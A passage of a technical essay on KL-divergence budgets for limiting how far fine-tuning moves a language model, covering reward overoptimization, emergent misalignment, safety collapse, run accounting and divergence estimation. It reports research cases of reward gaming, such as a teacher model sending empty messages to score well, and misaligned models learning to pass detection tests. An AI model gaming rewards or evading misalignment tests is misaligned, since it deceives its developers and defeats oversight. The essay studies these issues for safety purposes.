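| 1 in a billion | 25% | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 10 million |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to guarantee an improvement in true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. If the gains in proxy and true reward are both in standard deviations, then

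$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose r is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 4 and the proxy reward has risen by 1.8 standard deviations. The square root in the formula is then 1.2, so the true reward has risen by at least 0.75 standard deviations. If the proxy reward had risen by less than 1.2, the formula would not guarantee any rise in true reward. The bound depends on the gain in proxy reward as well as the distance the model has moved. An auditor would still need independent judgements of true reward to estimate r.

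Like Kosoy's version of quantilizing, this bound compares how often the two policies reach each situation as well as what they do there. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated patient with diabetes. Their proxy reward counted the cost of insulin, so a policy learned to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Its choices stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost none of the penalties that compare only choices can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

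In the glucose simulation, the reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty reduced it to −599. The best KL penalty on choices gave −73.4, no better than the reference. The best chi-squared penalty on situations and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward itself. A KL penalty on situations and actions reached −48.9, so most of the improvement came from measuring situations.

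For chatbots that give a single answer, the two ways of measuring are equivalent, and switching from KL to chi-squared had little effect. The reference scored 16.37, compared with 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. The KL results varied by 0.27 between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which a developer usually can't do.

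The distinction between distance and risk matters more for agents and robots, where small changes in behaviour can build up. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026) warns that keeping a robot's policy close to its pretrained version guarantees nothing about collisions or excessive force without further assumptions about the robot's controller and surroundings.

### When the reference only imitates people

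The limits in the table also assume that the developer knows how safe the reference model is, which is doubtful if that model only imitates trusted people. Cohen and colleagues explain how staying close to an imitator can fail.

Suppose the trusted people would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand because its training data can't rule that action out. A trained model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

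Their main theorem extends this to an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. Any explanation that fits the data can be altered by adding a clause under which behaviour switches to maximizing reward when a certain event first happens. Until then, the original and altered explanations make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can separate them. The altered explanation is b bits longer, so it keeps at least 2⁻ᵇ times the weight of the original. After the event, a policy that maximizes reward has a divergence of at most b bits from the imitator.

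If the extra clause takes 100 bits, it adds at most 69 nats to the distance over the agent's whole remaining life. A budget of 0.01 nats per token would allow that after about 7,000 tokens. More training data barely helps, because it only makes simple, unprecedented events rarer, and does so extremely slowly.

No real system is this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model. Mixtral, an open model, played both teacher and student in a written conversation. The researchers trained the teacher to get positive replies from the student, using a small classifier to score sentiment. They built the teacher so that it could not move more than 10 or 20 nats from the original Mixtral over a whole conversation of up to 256 tokens.

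The teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, giving the teacher a safe return. The teacher used most of its nats in the first few turns to establish this pattern. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more empty messages, so continuing the pattern used almost no more nats. GPT-3.5 preferred the original teacher's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat teacher's 89 percent of the time.

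Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the trained teacher was probably more than 10 nats from real human behaviour. Longer conversations with the same total budget had empty messages at least as often as shorter ones, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

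The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible explanation of the trusted people's behaviour. If the true explanation is among them, this probability is never higher than the people's own. A policy within some number of nats of the imitator is then within the same number of nats of the people. The imitator's probabilities sum to less than one, and the system uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. Nobody knows how to build this for a language model, and it would still have the weakness of average KL divergence for anything the trusted people do rarely rather than never.

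### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" show how much a small amount of training can change a model's behavior. In 2025, Betley and co-workers found that fine-tuning a chatbot to write insecure code could also make it suggest self-harm in reply to everyday questions. Later work produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters by training a rank-1 adapter, a very small add-on, on a few layers of the network.

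Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether keeping a model close to its original version prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from one of four domains, then asked it 24 open-ended questions on other matters. A second model judged whether the answers were misaligned. One safeguard was a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, measured on the training examples. Another penalized changes in the network's internal activations. A third mixed in 5 percent of ordinary safe examples, chosen because misaligned models found them especially unlikely. The original model gave misaligned answers 0.08 percent of the time. After fine-tuning, the percentages were:

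| Training data | No safeguard | KL penalty | Activation penalty | Selected safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 1.3 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90 percent of the misalignment in every domain, which is good evidence for limiting divergence. The activation penalty did almost nothing, so the choice of distance matters. The experiment compared penalties rather than models at known distances, so it doesn't show how many nats a model can move before it becomes misaligned. Each figure comes from a single training run.

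The penalty also prevented harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues made up arithmetic tasks in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean division. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to solve 30 to 38 percent of these. With the KL penalty it solved at most 1 percent, the same as before training. The penalty did much less damage on more realistic tasks. Accuracy on school mathematics after reinforcement learning was 87.7 percent with it and 90.7 percent without, and scores on questions in Faroese went up slightly. The selected safe examples didn't interfere with learning the swapped symbols. The model trained with them was also the least misaligned in the table, even though the KL penalty was the method meant to keep the model closest to the original.

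Other results further weaken the link between distance and risk. Kaczér and colleagues report a finding by Soligo and co-workers that a network's parameters need to change less to make it broadly misaligned than to make it misbehave only in the domain of the training data. A cap on parameter change would therefore favour the worse outcome. Soligo and co-workers also found that a KL penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but that it emerged after a little further training without the penalty. A model can therefore pass a check on its distance and still need only a little more training to become broadly misaligned.

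In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods of keeping misbehaviour narrow, and measured KL divergence on different prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to stop the harm from spreading to other subjects, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. One method added these examples to the training data at varying weights. Another penalized KL divergence from the original model on these examples only, leaving the model free to change on medical questions. The rest constrained the network's internal activations, its gradients or its adapters, or trained on pairs of good and bad answers.

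The KL penalty and training on pairs gave the best combinations of learning the medical task and behaving well elsewhere. Adding the examples without extra weight didn't help. One commenter found the gap between the KL penalty and the added examples surprising, because penalizing divergence on some answers should resemble training on answers sampled from the original model. All the methods traded some task performance for alignment.

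In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using data in which users who proposed an answer were always right. The model got better at arithmetic but also began to agree with users who were wrong, including about medicine and capital cities. To counter this, the researchers used examples of the assistant correcting false claims about capitals. The KL penalty again looked promising, but projecting the training updates away from those that affected these examples worked best. Results varied widely across six runs. The model stopped agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors only when the corrective examples were also about common divisors. A budget measured on one set of safety prompts may therefore be a poor guide to behavior on unrelated ones.

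Measurements of emergent misalignment are somewhat unstable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in answer length explained most of an apparent effect in which a few good examples realigned misaligned models almost at once. When the researchers equalized the lengths, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activations on a test question before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Part of the risk therefore depends on the starting model, which a measure of distance doesn't capture.

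### Losing safety through harmless training

Ordinary fine-tuning data can also weaken safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on standard instruction data for fewer than 100 steps. Refusals of adversarial prompts dropped sharply within the first five steps. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary examples and tracked its parameters along directions associated with safe and dangerous behaviour. The parameters drifted steadily in the dangerous direction, but safety held at first and then fell steeply.

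The two accounts differ on how soon the fall comes, but both describe a threshold rather than a gradual decline. If safety has such a threshold, a model that has used half its budget has not necessarily taken half the risk, and results from the first half of the budget are a poor guide to the risk of using the rest.

Moving away from the reference can also make a model safer. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies guard models, which screen requests and answers for other AI systems. Fine-tuning on a harmless dataset raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2 to 17.1 percent. When the researchers added a term that preserved the separation between harmful and harmless inputs, one guard model did better than the original, even though its internal representations had moved considerably. The term had sharpened the boundary between the two kinds of input. A budget that counted all movement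 would count this improvement against the developer's limit.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why some training might be harmless at any distance. It considers the optimal policy under a KL penalty when a program checks the answers. If an answer's safety is unrelated to whether it passes the check, average safety stays the same however far the policy moves. This is the zero-correlation case of the formula for chi-squared divergence. Whether real rewards meet this condition has to be tested, and ordinary coding rewards increased lying in *It's Just a Small Weapon*.

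### Where distance does predict harm

The strongest evidence that distance predicts harm is about forgetting. *RL's Razor* reports that a curve relating forgetting to KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in its small image-recognition network and 71 percent in language models. Other candidate predictors, including the size of the parameter change and the number of parameters changed, did not predict forgetting consistently. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would move the small network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the distance mattered more than the method.

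These results use KL divergence in the reverse of the usual direction, averaged over the base model's outputs, so the percentages may not apply to a budget measured in the usual direction.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested the same relation and found it weaker. The correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52 across its models, methods and tasks, so divergence accounted for 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. In the small models for which the paper lists divergences, reinforcement learning produced the least divergence and the least forgetting on every task. But a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that trained on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions lost 14 points on other tasks at a divergence of only 3.0, while a Llama model lost nothing after reinforcement learning on a number puzzle at a divergence of 70.6. Distance seems to be a fair guide when a developer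 compares very different amounts of movement on one task, but a poor guide across tasks, and a single cap for all training would depend on comparisons across tasks.

Developers learn more about safety from a model's distance from the original when they measure it on prompts where safety is at stake. *DataShield* (2026) scored harmless training examples by how likely they were to weaken safety, then fine-tuned one model on the 1,000 riskiest and another on the 1,000 least risky. On a set of harmful requests, the model trained on the low-risk examples stayed very close to the original. Measuring divergence only on the training task could not have shown this, because that task doesn't include the requests where refusals happen.

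The risk also depends on which tokens change. *SafeCOMM* (2025) fine-tuned chatbots on telecommunications data and compared their responses to unsafe requests with those of base models that had never had safety training. The fine-tuned models differed from the base models mainly in the first few tokens, so most of their remaining caution was in how an answer began. If training moves a model by one nat on each of the first five tokens of a 500-token answer and nowhere else, the average is only 0.01 nats per token, even though those five tokens may decide whether the model refuses.

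## Adding up distance across successive training runs

A developer may train a model many times before releasing it, and each run moves the model some distance from that run's starting point. Adding up the KL divergences of the runs usually gives the wrong total distance, and the sum can be far too low.

### Why nats don't simply add

Suppose a model's output is a single number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If training moves the centre of the curve by m units, the KL divergence between the old and new curves is m²/2, a formula Bun and Steinke prove in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016). Moving the centre one unit therefore gives a divergence of 0.5 nats. A developer who does this three times in the same direction, starting each run where the last one ended, would add up the three divergences and report 1.5 nats. But the centre is now three units from where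 it began, so the divergence from the original curve is 3²/2, or 4.5 nats. After ten runs, the recorded total would be 5 nats, while the actual divergence would be 50.

The square root of the KL divergence adds correctly in this example. Each run contributes √0.5, or about 0.71. The three runs add up to 2.12, and squaring that gives a KL divergence of 4.5.

Adding square roots works here because all three moves go in the same direction. If the output has several dimensions, the KL divergence is half the squared straight-line distance between the two centres. Two one-unit moves at right angles end √2 units from the start, which is 1 nat. Adding the two runs' divergences of 0.5 nats each gives this figure, while adding their square roots and squaring the result gives 2 nats. If the second run undoes the first, the true distance is zero. For bell curves of fixed width, adding square roots gives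 an upper limit on the true distance.

A language model can end up much farther from its reference model than the sum of the distances it moved in each training run. Suppose the reference model causes a disaster once in a billion outputs, a first run raises the rate to one in a thousand, and a second run raises it to one in two. The first run moves the model 0.013 nats and the second moves it 2.8, but the final model is 9.7 nats from the reference.

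| Two successive runs | Sum of divergences (nats) | Adding square roots (nats) | True distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, same direction | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bell curve, right angles | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Bell curve, second run undoes the first | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A rare disaster becomes common | 2.8 | 3.2 | 9.7 |

The worst-case ratio is easier to track because the factors from successive runs multiply. A developer can therefore add their logarithms to get an upper bound on the total distance.

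To get a safe total for KL divergence, the developer has to record something more about the earlier run. A special case of an inequality in Bun and Steinke is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_1)+\log\!\left(1+\chi^2(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)$$

where π₁ and π₂ are the models after the first and second runs and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. In the disaster example the last term is 6.9 nats, although the KL divergence of the same run was only 0.013. The bound comes to 12.4 nats, safely above the true 9.7.

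### Refreshing the reward model between runs

Gao and colleagues assumed that square roots add when they extended their single-run formula to iterated training, in which developers collect new human feedback and train a new reward model before each run. Let d be the total distance, measured as the square root of KL divergence, and divide it equally among k runs. Each run covers d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)). Adding up the k gains gives

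$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

The new term, b·d·log k, is the benefit of refreshing the reward model. It offsets part of the damage from the proxy's errors, so quality peaks at k times the distance, or k² times as many nats. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, quality peaks at 20 nats in a single run and at a combined 321 nats over four runs. Within each of the four, it still peaks 20 nats from that run's starting point.

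If the formula is right, a developer who wants to avoid overoptimization should cap the distance in each run rather than the total, and a lifetime cap taken from single-run experiments would discourage the good practice of refreshing the reward model. But the formula predicts that four runs improve true quality four times as much as one, which is hard to believe. It assumes a and b stay the same in every run, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of runs.

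*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of iterated training with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxy reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy. The best method trained each proxy on the data from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the original instruction-tuned model every time.

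Refreshing did allow more distance. The first-round policy's gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, while the scores of fourth-round policies stayed above zero even at high divergence. But the gains shrank after the third round, so the benefit did not keep growing as the formula predicts.

Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is the case the formula describes, went badly. Divergence from the original model compounded, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A new reward model apparently doesn't repair a policy that has already overoptimized. The experiments used small models and a simulated judge, but the result favours returning to the original model over continuing from the latest one.

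Adding up distance is also harder when each run restarts from the original model. The fourth-round policy is only one run away from that model, so summing all four rounds would overstate its distance. But the earlier policies still influenced it, because they generated much of the data used to train its reward model.

### Reference resets

In long reinforcement-learning runs, developers often replace the reference model with a newer checkpoint, which resets the measured distance to zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). DeepSeek explains that a policy may move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances room to explore against stable training.

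The KL penalty thus never covered more than 400 steps of movement. Suppose each of the 26 stretches moved the model by one nat. Adding these gives 26 nats. If all the moves went in the same direction, the total is instead found by adding their square roots and squaring the sum, which gives 676 nats.

In *Scaling Up RL*, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters at NVIDIA in eight successive runs, using about 16,000 hours of GPU time. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they sometimes replaced the reference with a recent checkpoint and cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates. Extending the first run had caused a sharp drop in programming scores, and at other times progress stalled while KL divergence suddenly rose. They explain that as the policy moves away from the reference, the KL penalty can come to dominate the training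 objective, so updates shrink. With these resets, the model kept improving.

NVIDIA reset the measurement to zero when KL divergence rose suddenly in its runs. Under a divergence budget, such a rise would be a reason to stop and investigate.

Resetting the reference model between training runs need not defeat a budget, because an audit can use a different reference from the one in the training penalty. If the developer keeps the original model, an auditor can compare the final model with it directly instead of adding up the distances from each run. The individual runs are still worth recording, since changes from two runs that cancel out on the auditor's prompts may not cancel out on other prompts.

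### Distillation, new base models and merging

Direct comparison gets harder when the final model was not trained starting from the original one. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, and it can pick up habits the teacher learned from its reward even if the student has had no reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's models show how long a chain of training runs can become. To prepare DeepSeek-R1, the company collected R1-Zero's reasoning on thousands of problems, kept readable answers with correct results, and had them rewritten in a more natural style. It fine-tuned a model on this material, began R1's own reinforcement learning from that model, and later distilled R1 into several smaller models. NVIDIA's eight runs started from one of these smaller models. A ledger that began with NVIDIA's runs would omit all the reinforcement learning used to train R1-Zero and R1.

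The student's distance from its own earlier checkpoint shows how much the student changed, but not how heavily its teacher was optimized. Its distance from the teacher doesn't show that either, because a perfect copy of a badly overoptimized teacher is zero nats away from it. The teacher's optimization record would therefore have to accompany its outputs.

A fresh pretraining run has no trusted earlier checkpoint. The developer could compare the new model with the previous generation, but every difference in knowledge and wording would count toward the distance. A difference of only 0.2 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 500-token answer, far more than any budget discussed so far. The developer could instead test the new model thoroughly and restart the count at zero. That is a reference reset on a larger scale, and the new model may have learned from text that earlier, heavily optimized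 models wrote.

Merging is less troublesome if all the merged models descend from the same reference. Suppose a developer trains nine specialists, each 10 nats from the reference. A system that picked one of them at random for each answer would be at most 10 nats away, because KL divergence is convex (mixing distributions can't raise it above the average). Adding up the specialists' distances would give 90 nats. But developers usually average the models' parameters instead of mixing their outputs. Neither figure is a reliable bound in that case, so they have to measure the merged model itself.

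The closest evidence on how averaging affects overoptimization comes from Wolf and colleagues, who also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final policies. Average scores improved steadily, but the runs that had overoptimized most severely did not recover.

### Choosing among finished runs

Developers also train several versions of a model and release the best one. This applies optimization pressure without changing any model. If a laboratory trains 16 versions that differ only by chance and keeps the one with the highest score, the best-of-n formula gives

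$$\log 16-\tfrac{15}{16}\approx 1.8\ \text{nats}$$

None of the 16 training logs would record this, since each log covers only its own run.

The 1.8 nats is the distance between the chosen model and one picked at random from the same 16. It covers everything the chosen model will ever write, because the choice is made only once. Choosing the best of 16 can make any outcome at most 16 times as likely, so if one training run in a thousand produces a model with a hidden dangerous tendency, the chosen model has that tendency with a probability of at most 1.6 percent. Selection among finished runs therefore applies quite mild pressure.

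Choosing the best of several training runs becomes less mild if the laboratory repeats it. Choosing the best of 16 at each of ten stages adds up to 18 nats, and the worst-case ratio is 16¹⁰, about a trillion. The distances can be added because each choice is a separate event that the laboratory compares with a random choice at the same stage. An auditor can calculate the total only if the laboratory keeps a record of the runs it discarded.

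### Reusing safety tests

When developers use safety test scores to choose between runs, repeated selection can also make the test a less reliable measure of safety. Opinions differ on whether developers should train on such tests or hold them back.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues for keeping misalignment detectors out of training. In its example, a laboratory has many ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that really has the goals its developers intend, but only 10 percent of the ideas work. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass. If the laboratory trains against the test, the misaligned models probably learn to pass, and a model that passes is still only about 10 percent likely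 to be aligned.

Suppose the laboratory instead saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails, and tries another idea at random. Aligned models that pass make up 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent of all runs, and misaligned models that pass make up 0.9 × 0.1, also 9 percent. A model that passes is therefore 50 percent likely to be aligned. The laboratory is quantilizing over training runs with q = 0.18, which uses 1.7 nats of the divergence budget and makes any kind of model at most 5.6 times as likely as before.

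The 50 percent figure depends on favourable numbers. In the post's own less favourable example, only 1 percent of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, which gives 2 percent. One commenter expected ideas to succeed or fail together, because alignment may turn out to be easy or hard in general. Suppose there is an even chance that 20 percent of ideas work and an even chance that none do, which keeps the average at 10 percent. A model that passes on the first attempt is then still 50 percent likely to be aligned, but one that passes after ten failures is only 19 percent likely to be, because the failures suggest that none of the ideas work. Someone who sees only the final pass would therefore greatly overestimate the chance that the model is aligned.

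Another commenter objected that the share of aligned models that training produces by default isn't special, and that training on a safety test may raise it. If doing so raised the share from 10 to 60 percent but made the test worthless, the laboratory would still be better off than if it had held the test back.

The objection's arithmetic is correct, but the laboratory then could not check that the share had risen. That seems a strong reason to keep at least some tests out of training, even if developers train on others.

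A test can also be only partly held back, because developers look at past scores when choosing what to try next. According to the post, this can overfit the test, but much less than direct training would. In NVIDIA's eight runs, for example, the validation problems used to help decide when to reset and what to change included parts of the benchmarks on which *Scaling Up RL* reports its final results, so some of the reported improvement may come from selection.

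### Accounting methods from differential privacy

Differential privacy is the best-developed example of a budget that people use up over many steps. It is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a database while revealing little about any one person in it. Each analysis adds random noise to its answer. The privacy loss, ε, is the most that changing one person's data can raise or lower the log-probability of any answer.

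Composition theorems give the total loss from many analyses. In the basic theorem the losses add, so 10,000 analyses with ε = 0.01 have a total of 100, which is practically no protection. The advanced theorem gives a total of about 6.3 for the same analyses because positive and negative log-ratios partly cancel, apart from a one-in-a-million chance of a larger loss.

Rényi accounting gives a slightly better figure with simpler sums. Rényi divergence is a family of distances indexed by an order α. At order 1 it is the KL divergence, and as the order grows it approaches the logarithm of the worst-case ratio. Bun and Steinke describe each analysis by a number ρ such that the divergence of every order α is at most ρα. The ρ values add across analyses. Each analysis in the example has a ρ of at most 0.00005, so the total is at most 0.5, which converts to a privacy loss of about 5.8.

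These theorems assume someone fixes the losses in advance. In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) studied analysts who see earlier results before deciding what to do next and how much privacy loss to allow. In one of their examples, an analyst keeps asking questions until an answer exceeds a threshold, much as a developer might keep training until a safety score is high enough. No useful limit on the total loss exists beforehand, because nobody knows when the process will end.

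They defined two tools for this situation. A privacy filter halts the work before the loss exceeds a fixed budget. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and reports an upper bound on the loss so far. Simple addition works for both, but the advanced theorem does not work when applied to losses that the analyst chose along the way. An odometer also sometimes has to give a looser bound than a filter.

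Later work removed most of the penalty for filters. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) constructs filters that match the advanced theorem exactly, and *DDUO* (2021) notes that Feldman and Zrnic had built both tools for Rényi accounting. The problem can return with more detailed accounting. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) proves that when an entire curve describes the privacy loss, the natural stopping rule can fail within two steps. According to *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026), a single number must generally overstate the loss for the guarantee to hold.

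A divergence budget could borrow differential privacy's distinction between filters and odometers, since a rule that stops training (a filter) needs different guarantees from a running total for an auditor (an odometer). It could also round up its estimates of divergence, as privacy accounting does. The composition theorems are harder to apply to successive training runs, because they add losses across many outputs while the two databases being compared stay the same, whereas each training run starts from the model the last one produced.

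Differential privacy has a different result for chains. If ρ limits the effect of changing one person's data, k²ρ limits the effect of changing k people's data, and Bun and Steinke show that normal distributions reach this limit. With ρ = 0.5 and k = 3, the limit is 4.5 nats, as in the opening example. This limit applies to a chain of training runs only if the developer limits the Rényi divergence of every order in each run.

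Processing an answer can't increase the privacy loss. This rule applies to distillation, because a student is a processed version of its teacher's outputs, but the resulting bound is useless because the student learns from so many of them. If each output is 5 nats from what the reference model would have written, 100,000 of them add up to 500,000 nats.

A privacy engineer also has two advantages over an AI developer. The engineer chooses the noise and can prove a bound on the privacy loss before the analysis runs, while the developer has to estimate the distance from samples after training. Bounding the privacy loss also directly limits the harm in question, whereas KL divergence is at best a rough guide to the harm a model might do.

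The most direct use of differential privacy may be to protect safety tests. Rogers and colleagues mention that its composition results had recently provided guarantees of statistical validity for analysts who query the same data repeatedly. Whoever runs a safety test could likewise report only noisy scores and retire the test once a filter's budget ran out. This would limit how closely developers could fit their models to the particular questions, but it would not help if the test measured the wrong thing or if the model could tell it was being tested.

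## Measuring and enforcing the distance in a training run

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Keeping a running total requires the KL divergence for each training run. Developers can't compute it exactly, because its definition sums over every possible output, so they estimate it by averaging the log-ratios of sampled answers. In Lambert's procedure in *Regularization*, each model scores a sampled answer in a single pass, and the answer's log-ratio is the difference between the two models' summed token log-probabilities.

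The average is noisy. A single log-ratio can be negative even though the true divergence can't, and when the two models are close, positive and negative log-ratios nearly cancel. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared the plain average, k₁, with two alternatives. Let r be an output's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained model. The three estimators average these quantities over the trained model's outputs:

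$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r$$

Schulman tried them on pairs of bell curves with known divergences. As multiples of the true value, the bias and the standard deviation for a single sample were:

| Estimator | Bias at 0.005 nats | Standard deviation at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Standard deviation at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
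| k₂ | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k₃ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

If the true value is 0.005 nats, a developer would need 40,000 samples with k₁ but only about 200 with k₃ to get the standard error down to a tenth of that value. k₃'s advantage nearly disappears at half a nat. k₃ is unbiased because r averages 1 over the trained model's outputs, and it is never negative because log r never exceeds r − 1.

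k₃ can do much worse with real language models. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2, to write positive film reviews. They estimated the divergence from one review for each of 512 prompts. k₁ gave an average of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k₃ gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The trained model still wrote an occasional negative review, to which the original model assigned a much higher probability, so r was very large. They attribute the low average to numerical errors in computing r, and an underestimate like this could let a training run exceed its budget.

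Amini and colleagues recommend a different estimator. At each position in a sampled answer, both models already compute a probability for every possible next token. The estimator uses all of these probabilities, rather than only those of the sampled token, to calculate the exact divergence at that position, then sums the divergences across positions. It gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.11, and it can't go negative.

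No estimator of this kind can measure the worst-case ratio. Suppose training has raised the probability of a dangerous output from one in a billion to one in 10,000, a factor of 100,000. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 90 percent chance of missing it, and the output adds only about 0.001 nats to the average. To cap the ratio, a laboratory therefore has to build the cap into how the system selects outputs, as best-of-n sampling does.

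### Prompts, temperature and length

The average is also taken over prompts, so it can hide a large change on a few of them. If a model has moved 50 nats on 1 percent of prompts and 0.1 nats on the rest, the reported average is about 0.6 nats.

Sampling settings also affect the measured distance. Before turning a model's raw token scores into probabilities, the software usually divides them by a number called the temperature, and a temperature below 1 favours the likelier tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 end up at about 0.77 and 0.23, which is 0.012 nats away. If every token in a 500-token answer were like this, a model at temperature 0.7 would be 6 nats from the same model at temperature 1, without any training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, avoided this by building the lower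 temperature into the reference model. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result also stops being an estimate of KL divergence if the tokens come from any source other than the distribution that supplies the probabilities.

A model can give different probabilities even when its parameters haven't changed, because developers usually generate answers with one program, optimized for speed, and update the model with another. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the two programs gave different token probabilities for the same 30-billion-parameter model. A developer can check for this by first measuring the distance with the same parameters loaded in both programs.

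Length has the largest effect on the total distance. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token answer and 500 nats over an agent's 50,000-token episode. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats with a model that wrote only 24 tokens at a time, which allowed an average of a third of a nat per token. Over 50,000 tokens, the same 8 nats would allow 0.00016 per token. The total also grows when a model learns to write more. At 0.01 nats per token, a model that starts reasoning for 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000 goes from 10 nats to 100.

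Published KL figures don't all use the same unit. *SAFE* (Maity, 2026) averages log-ratios over tokens, while Ziegler and colleagues add them up over the whole continuation. A "KL of 0.03" could therefore mean 0.03 nats per answer or 0.03 nats per token, which is about 5 nats for a 160-token answer. Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the teacher who sent empty messages is a good reason to cap the total, but a total cap that suits short answers would forbid almost any training on long tasks.

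### Hidden reasoning and tool outputs

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before the answer, and an outsider may see only the answer. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses the chain rule for KL divergence, which splits the total when one groups responses by their final answer:

$$D_{\text{full response}}=D_{\text{answer}}+\text{average of }D_{\text{response given the answer}}$$

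Neither term can be negative, so comparing answers alone can only understate the distance. Suppose training raises the share of correct answers from 50 to 90 percent, a divergence of 0.37 nats, and shifts 5,000 tokens of reasoning by 0.01 nats each. Checking only whether the answers are correct would capture 0.37 nats out of a total of about 50. The same inequality means that a cap on the divergence between full responses also caps the divergence between outcomes.

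Hiding the reasoning makes even the smaller figure harder to compute. An answer's probability is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, so a single pass through the model can't compute it. For short answers, one can estimate it by counting how often each answer appears in samples, but this is infeasible for essays or programs.

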